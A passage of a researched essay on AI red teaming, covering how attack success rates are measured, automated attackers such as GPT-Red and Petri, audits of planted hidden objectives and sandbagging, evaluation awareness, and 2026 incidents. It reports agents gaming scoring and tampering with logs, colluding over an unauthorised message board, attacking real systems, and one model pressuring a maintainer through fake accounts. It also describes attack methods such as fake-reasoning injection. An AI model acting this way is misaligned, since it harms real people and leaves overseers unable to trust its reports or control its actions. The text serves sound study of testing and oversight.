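This evidence has limits. The researcher's labels are one person's judgement, and the gap between the models under the HarmBench classifier could be due to chance. Large differences also depended much less on the choice of grader. Wan and colleagues tried a second attack, which disables refusals inside the model, and all eight graders rated it 58 to 91 percentage points more successful than the first.

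Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when a comparison of success rates means something. They treat the measured rate as an estimate of a probability that nobody can observe directly. For an attack that gets one try at each request, that probability is:

α = Pr[s(R; P) = 1], with P drawn from D

Here D is the whole range of harmful requests that matter, P is one of them, and R is the model's response. The criterion s equals 1 if the response really is the kind of harm the testers care about, and 0 if it isn't. The threat model supplies both D and s, along with the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's tools and knowledge. A red team has only a sample of n requests and a judge J, a person or a program that stands in for s. It therefore calculates:

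ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

Comparing two success rates is valid if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the sample and judge measure both well. A larger sample makes the estimates steadier, but it does not correct a judge that misclassifies refusals as bomb-making advice.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the first condition to a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Red teamers can make a similar mistake with the number of tries. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attack works 1% of the time and its inventors count a request as broken if any of 50 tries succeeds. They will report a success rate of about 39%. A rival attack that works 20% of the time, measured with one try per request, will look about half as effective, although each try is twenty times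 as likely to succeed.

### Results that stay private

Outsiders can't check the grading rule, or anything else, if the results are never published. In October 2024 the US standards institute NIST and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, held a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues, who include its organisers, write that they chose the testers from the best performers in an earlier online exercise with 457 participants. The targets included Meta's Llama and a Synthesia tool that generates video avatars.

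The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells a WIRED investigation. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also reported that some categories in NIST's own list of AI risks, which they used as a guide, were too vague to be useful.

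NIST never published their report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the institute held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Decoder quotes a former NIST employee who said it had been "very difficult" to release such studies even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department, which oversees it, declined to comment, so the account of the motive comes from unnamed sources. But one of the testers confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that NIST had not published the report, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. When Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise that October, they left out the results and referred only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

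In November 2025 NIST released *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a report on a separate pilot covering seven applications from five organisations. The red teamers had mild tasks that stood in for serious ones. For instance, they tried to make an application reveal the ending of a television series, as a substitute for leaking private information.

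Annotators had trouble grading even spoilers. Appendix tables from NIST (2025) show that they answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741 when asked whether an application had broken its rules. NIST calls the applications A, B and C in its tables of example scores and warns readers not to compare them because each did a different task. This is careful science, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular product. The unpublished report could have helped, at least for Gujarati speakers using a product built on Llama.

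### How well the replies hold up

Developers can reply that red teaming is one of several tools they use. The six exercises support this, because every model involved had also gone through other kinds of test. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside the industry, from Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft. When NIST invited comments on red teaming, companies with experience of it were among those asking for clearer guidance.

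It would therefore be unfair to accuse developers in general of believing that a completed exercise proves a model safe. But the charge that red teaming is theatre concerns the impression it gives outsiders. A customer who reads that experts spent months testing a model can't know which languages they skipped unless the company says so.

The complaint about narrow testing is only partly out of date. Microsoft's red team attacks whole products, which is how it found the outdated video software. But testing a product doesn't settle whether the company should build it at all. A company can reasonably give that question to someone else, but then a good red-team report is no evidence that anyone considered it.

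Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A published jailbreak can help the next attacker, and Anthropic withheld the details of its national security tests of Claude 2 because it considered them too sensitive. CSET adds that companies have proprietary data to protect. These reasons apply to the attacks themselves but hardly to the number of testers, the hours they worked, the cost, the risks that nobody tested, or whether the developer fixed what the testers found. The critics are right about all of these, and a developer could publish most of them without helping an attacker.

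Delay can also have much the same effect as secrecy. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data and told OpenAI 90 days before they published. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work, but only after the paper came out. In that case, publishing the attack may have helped users more than the private warning did.

The criticism of success rates matters least when a red team is only looking for weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming traditionally produced descriptions of weaknesses rather than scores. The kitchenware shop had decided in advance that a stranger must never reach another customer's order, so one successful delivery note was enough to act on, whatever the success rate. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have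 missed.

The criticism is much stronger when developers use the rates to rank models or to show that a safeguard works. CSET suggests running the same exercise on a version of the model without its safeguards to measure what they contribute. OpenAI's comparison of how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol refused forbidden requests is informative if both models faced the same requests, the same number of tries and the same grader. The gap of more than 30 percentage points would probably remain under a different grader, though a gap of two or three points might not. A rival company's figure from a different test would be almost useless for judging which model is safer.

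## The case for automated tests and monitoring after release

The kitchenware shop's exercise took six people a total of 220 hours and covered one version of one agent. If the shop changed the underlying model every month, repeating the exercise each time would take 2,640 hours a year, more than one full-time job. The shop would probably test the first version thoroughly and later versions hardly at all. Supporters of automation conclude that long human testing before release is no longer the best use of a developer's time. They argue that machines can try far more cases on every version, and that real users will run into problems no tester thought of. They think a developer should release carefully, monitor closely and fix problems quickly. OpenAI made part of this argument when critics objected to its shorter test times.

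### One model attacks another

The basic method comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested DeepMind's Gopher model. Handwritten test questions were expensive and therefore few, so the researchers had another language model write them and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The simplest way to get questions was to ask for them. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the writing model for questions that drew offensive replies. They called the method "one promising tool (among many needed)".

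Most automated red teaming now follows the same steps:

1. A person describes the failure to look for, and a model writes inputs meant to cause it.
2. The target answers.
3. A grader, which may be another model or an ordinary program, scores each answer.
4. The writing model sees the scores and writes new inputs that build on the ones that worked.

The last step makes a large difference. When Feffer and colleagues tested different red-teaming instructions, they first sent the model-written attacks to the targets unrevised. This didn't work, so they had to add a program that refines each attack based on the target's reply.

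However, a writing model that gets rewards only for success tends to repeat itself. OpenAI found that automated red teamers often either reuse known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. A developer can steer between these faults by rewarding novelty as well as success. A simple version of the reward is:

score = success rate + w × novelty

Novelty ranges from 0 for a copy of an earlier attempt to 1 for something completely different, and the developer chooses the weight w. The invented figures below describe three attempts to get a refund from the shop's agent.

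| Attempt | Success rate | Novelty | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known trick, reworded | 35% | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| New trick | 15% | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Gibberish | 0% | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The writing model keeps rewording the old trick if it gets no reward for novelty, and it learns to write gibberish if the reward is too large. Only a moderate reward favours the new trick, even though that trick works less often than the old one.

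These systems are fast. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool that lets an operator state goals in ordinary language while an agent assembles the attacks. It ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. A person spending two minutes on each would need about 258 hours. The tool's developers reported a success rate of about 85%, which suggests that the target was easy, so the result is better evidence of the tool's speed than of the quality of its attacks.

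### OpenAI's GPT-Red

The strongest evidence that automated attackers can be skilled comes from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained only to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training it through self-play against a collection of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, usually through a prompt injection. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as success.

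OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a real agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The kitchenware shop's testers were looking for much the same failures.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack plants text that looks like the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats a false conclusion as one it has already checked. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested whether the new model was safer only because it refused more, and found that its ordinary abilities were unaffected.

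How safe GPT-5.6 looks depends on the attacks counted. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The Next Web's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) reports that just under 23% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks still worked on GPT-5.6, down from more than 90% on an older GPT-5. OpenAI trained the model against the same attacker it used to measure the improvement, so an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

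People had used something very similar to the fake-reasoning attack a year before OpenAI presented it as GPT-Red's discovery. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on Gray Swan's contest with 1.8 million attempts, lists "faux reasoning" among the participants' most common strategies. OpenAI co-sponsored the contest. In September 2026 it disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm. Cross (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents in a simulation copied the planted text into their own emails and files, though OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. Researchers had described such worms by 2024. GPT-Red is clearly very good at finding working attacks, but these cases are weaker evidence that it comes up with new ideas.

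### Agents that run whole conversations

Many failures involve no attacker and appear only over a long exchange. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that tests models for tendencies such as deception and flattery. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools the model being tested tries to use, adapting to what that model does. A "judge" model then reads the conversation and scores it. Anthropic says testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

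The shop could write a seed to test whether its agent lies to a customer after a refund fails. The auditor would play the customer, invent an order, and send back an error message when the agent tried to issue the refund. The judge would check whether the agent admitted that the refund had failed. A human tester could do the same, but would need a fake payment service and an hour or so for each variation.

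Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each target model on 181 seed scenarios with two different auditors, which gave 362 conversations per model. Three judges from different companies scored each conversation. Capable models sometimes notice that they are being tested and behave better, so Anthropic rewrote many of the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible. Together, these changes roughly halved how often Claude models recognised the test. They also made the planted temptations less conspicuous, and some models missed them.

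Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to check whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a real product. This version also works with Bloom, a tool that examines a single behaviour in depth. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people won't see the results as coming from a company that sells models.

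Bloom generates scenarios from a description of the behaviour, so two teams with different descriptions will run different tests. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* therefore asks users to publish their full settings with their results. People still choose what to look for. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and concluded that instructions written by people still limit which harms automated red teaming can find.

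Agents can also help repair failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known kinds of failure to fix, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements held up in Petri audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten failures already had a benchmark, which a new failure lacks until someone notices it. If agents can repair known failures this well, people are more useful working on failures that nobody has described yet.

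### People against machines

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere compared human and automated attackers on the same defences. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

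The cheapest automated tests rerun saved attacks on every new version, but they can miss weaknesses that reworded attacks would expose. In one test of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, a standard planted instruction never worked, so a company that ran only that attack would have seen a perfect score. An automated search for better wording worked in 75% of scenarios, typically after about 58 tries.

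Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios matched ones the automated search had attempted. The participants as a group broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. That comparison favors the participants, because hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search had one run of up to 800 tries. Of the three participants who attempted every scenario, the best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

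More runs of the search might have closed the gap. If each run had a 69% chance of success on every scenario, three runs would break about 97% of them. But more runs would add nothing if the search's methods could not break the remaining scenarios. The researchers expected repeated runs to help, though they saw no completely new strategy among the successful attacks.

GPT-Red's results nine months later were the opposite. OpenAI rebuilt a set of scenarios from another Gray Swan contest and tested them on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants could switch freely between scenarios and models, whose names were hidden, and a few skilled people produced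 a large share of the successes. A low human score on one model could therefore reflect how little time people spent on it as well as how hard it was to attack.

Even so, a gap of 71 percentage points is too large to dismiss. GPT-Red also had far more training than the search that Nasr and colleagues used, since OpenAI spent about as much computing on training it as on some of its largest runs of that kind. A specially trained model is now probably better than most people at attacks that use a single planted instruction and have a clear test of success. The advantage may not extend much further. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the system has had less training on long conversations, on images and sound, and on jailbreaks that draw out forbidden content. The Next Web reports that human testers still catch things GPT-Red misses, and quotes Jessica Ji, a security analyst at CSET, who expects human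 expertise to remain "very important".

The shop can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it in-house so that criminals can't get hold of it, but smaller companies can still benefit from attacks that people have already found. The organisers of the 2025 contest saved 4,700 of the participants' best attacks and ran them against 19 models. Most of the models, including some that had not been in the contest, broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. Once people had devised the attacks, a machine could repeat them with little effort. Because the collection will become outdated, Dziemian and colleagues planned to keep holding contests with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, counts six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

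### When the grader is wrong

If a program makes 100,000 attempts to get harmful answers from a model, another program has to grade the answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of the answers are harmful, and that the grader flags 90% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 real failures and 999 false alarms. At two minutes each, a person can check these in about 36 hours, while checking all 100,000 answers would take more than 3,300. The grader will miss ten harmful answers, which might seem acceptable given the time saved.

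But the grader's mistakes are no longer random once the writing model is trained on its scores. The writing model gets the same reward for a reply the grader wrongly flags as for a real failure, so it learns to produce whichever is easier. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the writing model generated a prompt asking a Llama 2 chatbot how to tell whether a cat was a good friend. The chatbot replied politely that cats can't be friends with humans, and the grader put the probability that this reply was toxic at about 99%.

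In the same study, no human participant could draw out a reply that the grader rated above 50%. The researchers took this as a sign of the machine's strength, but it may partly show that people trying to provoke abuse don't think of asking harmless questions, such as one about their cat. Nasr and colleagues also found that attackers could fool model-based graders, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

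Someone will notice a false alarm, but nobody sees the failure when the grader and the target share a blind spot. For example, the shop's agent might tell a customer that a glass dish is safe under a hot grill. If the grader learned the same mistake from the same web pages, it will mark the answer as correct in every one of 100,000 tests.

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 20% of harmful answers independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. If all three miss the same answers, the figure stays at 20%. Petri's use of judges from three companies should reduce this risk, but the companies train their models on much of the same public text. Practitioners who distrust automated tools are right to worry about this. People can find these shared mistakes by reading a sample of the answers that passed, because an answer that every grader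 misses is never flagged.

The problem is smaller when an ordinary program can check the result, as it can with the shop's refunds. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used such a program to check whether agents had carried out the forbidden action. They used a model to judge whether the agent's final message hid the action from the user.

### Release in stages, watch and repair

After testing, a developer can release a new version in stages, giving it to a small share of users, watching for trouble, and widening access only if things go well. Filters and account monitoring stay in place throughout, and staff turn new failures into tests. If a problem is serious, the developer rolls back to the previous version. ITPro quotes OpenAI describing a similar approach to cybersecurity, which combines access limits, monitoring, and teams that detect and respond to threats.

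The benefit of a small first stage is easy to misunderstand. The invented chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and fails badly in 1 of every 100,000. Suppose monitoring detects one failure in five, and the developer needs two days to fix the problem after the first alert.

| | 1% of users | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 1 | 100 |
| Average number of failures up to the first alert | 5 | 5 |
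| Average time to the first alert | 5 days | 1.2 hours |
| Further failures during the repair | 2 | 200 |
| Total | 7 | 205 |

The small stage spreads the failures that occur before the first alert over a longer time but doesn't reduce their number. The benefit comes after the alert, because far fewer people encounter the failure while the developer is repairing it.

Microsoft's limited preview of Bing Chat worked roughly this way, since its first users soon found the problems with long sessions. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a less encouraging case. A small trial is of little use if the developer measures the wrong thing, and the one before this release only made the update look good.

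The first users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI sensibly gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers at first, but how they use those abilities can't show what criminals will do.

Bounties fill part of this gap by paying strangers to attack the real product. Reflection is helping to fund a three-week bounty run by Gray Swan, in which participants attack agents with the same surrounding software that customers use. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's new arena offers $300,000 in prizes. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, at about one for every 31, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks, so many seem to remain undiscovered. A longer exercise before release would have found more of them, but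 not all, so testing has to continue afterwards.

### Harm that the developer can't undo

This approach accepts some failures in order to learn about them. If each of the seven failures in the example were a wrongly paid refund of £150, the total would be £1,050, which even a small shop could afford. But even one failure would be too many if it gave a user useful help with a biological weapon, because the user would still have the answer after the developer closed the account.

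Automated tests before release can't fully settle whether a model helps people with the most dangerous kinds of misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three methods for testing these risks: automated questions and tasks, attacks by human experts, and uplift trials. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. The result depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt, and testers can't get it quickly by running more copies of a program. For these risks, human testing before release is still worth the time.

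Monitoring and rollback also depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back, and users can remove the model's trained refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

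Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse to a range of models. The leading model with published weights gave forbidden help 44% of the time. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. The developers also trained their models differently, so the gap may not be due to publishing the weights. But the developer of a closed model can add a filter the day after release, while the developer of a published model has to get most of its protections working beforehand.

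A model can also do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a staged release could not have limited the damage. Developers also use models internally, and Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones. A model that sabotaged this work could damage its successors even if no customer had used it. A developer that counts on learning from customers would need to start testing and monitoring much earlier, before its own staff rely on the model.

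Automated audits can help at that stage. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not accuse either of two harmless models. Someone deciding by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and a model that concealed its aims would be harder to catch.

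## Does red teaming find the failures that matter?

A red team's report lists the failures the team found, but it can't show how many they missed. Judging that requires other evidence of the model's failures. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether testers find it. A developer can compare the red team's findings with the failures that turn up later in use. Several teams can also test the same model separately and compare their lists.

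All of these methods can mislead. A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident. Failures in use are real, but people notice only some of them, and in hindsight almost any failure looks like something the testers should have caught. Separate teams may miss the same flaws.

The overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If one team finds n₁ failures, the other finds n₂, and m failures are on both lists, the estimated total is:

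N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Two red teams that test the same model separately can compare their lists to estimate how many failures it has, using a formula ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose, with invented figures, that one team finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's failures, so it probably found about a third of all failures. That makes the total about 30, of which the two teams have found 18. The estimate is too low if some failures are easy for everyone to find, because the lists then overlap more. If 8 failures were on both lists, the formula would give a total of 15, of which the teams had found 14. This would suggest they had nearly finished, even if the model also had failures in Welsh and neither team had tested it in that language.

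### Planted flaws

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known experiment with a planted flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues gave a model the secret aim of exploiting mistakes made by the scoring models that developers use in training. The model learned about these mistakes from invented documents. According to one document, the scoring models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit its aim.

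Four teams had three days to investigate the model without being told about its hidden aim. Three of them could search the training data and examine the model's internals as well as talk to it, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, much like an outsider with an ordinary account, and it failed. That failure might have been due to skill or luck rather than limited access, but it suggests that conversation alone may not be enough to expose a model that hides something.

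Anthropic later gave an auditing agent the same puzzle. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time. The researchers had used the same model while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and taught them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, questioned each one and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The agent succeeded 58% of the time with the most useful extra tool, a helper model that wrote many text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat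 format.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent with this tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool hardly helped when a model had learned from example conversations and had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these models is more like one that developed a bad behaviour by accident, so a developer can't use the percentages to estimate how often its own audits succeed. A stronger model than Haiku might also have done better.

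Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on purpose, is a particular problem for release decisions because it could keep the model below a danger threshold. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people at AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

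The searchers spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin.

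Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer may be able to remove sandbagging, then, without knowing whether there was any. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging tied to a password may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that a model reasons its way into. They also point out that two games with ten models and one team of searchers are too few to estimate how often the methods work.

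Planted flaws can also show where an audit loses evidence. When Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, their auditing agent produced about 2,100 conversations from some 700 starting situations. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded the other two behaving badly and even stating their intentions, and it had usually flagged the individual conversations. The averages hid this evidence because all five models tested often behaved erratically. The human auditor found it within two hours by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

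### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to look in the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation seems artificial. Anthropic reported such remarks in about 13% of automated test conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. This method misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

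Researchers can also test whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models this way. A high score shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but it may not consider the question otherwise. A more direct method is to change how real a scenario looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

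Evaluation awareness makes a good result less informative, more so than a bad one. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The test normally flags 8 of those 10 and none of the harmless models.

| | No model recognises the test | Half the dangerous models recognise it and behave well |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 8 | 4 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 2 | 6 |
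| Harmless models that pass | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Chance that a model that failed is dangerous | 100% | 100% |

Passing is now much weaker evidence of safety, but every model that fails is still dangerous.

UK AISI found both reassuring and worrying results when it tested whether Claude models would undermine safety research. Newer models refused to help with the research much less often than earlier ones, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test. It also found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, and evaluation awareness is no reason to ignore that result.

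The incidents of July 2026 make it hard for a developer to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model seemed to treat the test as a game and perhaps would never attack a real company.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 7 to 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but they shared an unauthorised message board. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

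About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

The break-in happened before release, during a test of hacking ability. There is little public evidence about whether earlier tests gave any warning. OpenAI's honeypot tests did catch GPT-5.6 Sol attacking security systems, but the company published those results only after the break-in. Testing one agent at a time would also have missed much of the problem, because the agents built on each other's discoveries. The separate sandboxes gave little protection once the agents could communicate.

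### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all in exercises from an outside company, Irregular. In a later assessment, it added a fourth. The exercises were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

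| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
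| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used a victim's credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was in a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

The research model may have stopped its attack by chance. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

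Anthropic's researchers also edited Mythos 5's record to make the surroundings look more real and ran the model again. It admitted more often that it might do real harm, but attacked about as much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. In July the company had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but it now also called them misalignment, meaning that the models had not acted as their developer intended.

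These exercises were part of Anthropic's regular pre-release testing. Earlier tests had found milder signs of the same tendencies. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic says its audits "did not warn us" of anything this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area.

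The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and nobody noticed it until August. The exercise had produced the kind of failure that testers look for, but its record was one of thousands, and Anthropic missed it in a July search. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as severe.

Other safeguards had mixed results when Anthropic tested them on the incidents afterwards. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main attacks. But monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5, because they also accepted its argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic believes that a properly isolated network would have prevented the incidents.

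### The UK institute's test

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and turned off some of their safeguards to learn what the models could do. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one in the other 79. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* lists 19 separate actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

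In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI knows of no real harm. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

Earlier testing had not prepared AISI for this either, and Cyber Daily quotes it as saying the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The challenge had been set up incorrectly and had no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. AISI also hadn't realised that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, might need explicit instructions not to manipulate people.

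Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning while attacking real people.

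AISI and Anthropic studied the incident separately. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two teams disagree about why the newer models attacked less. The improvement could come from better training, or the newer models could be better at recognising a test.

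Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident also leaves it unclear how the models would act on real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. If the systems were real, they might stop, or they might convince themselves that those were simulated too.

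UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. This is sensible, but a model in a sealed environment encounters fewer real people and websites, so it may recognise the test more easily. Testers can reduce this problem with better simulations, but it would be unsafe to solve it by giving a dangerous model unrestricted internet access.

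### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

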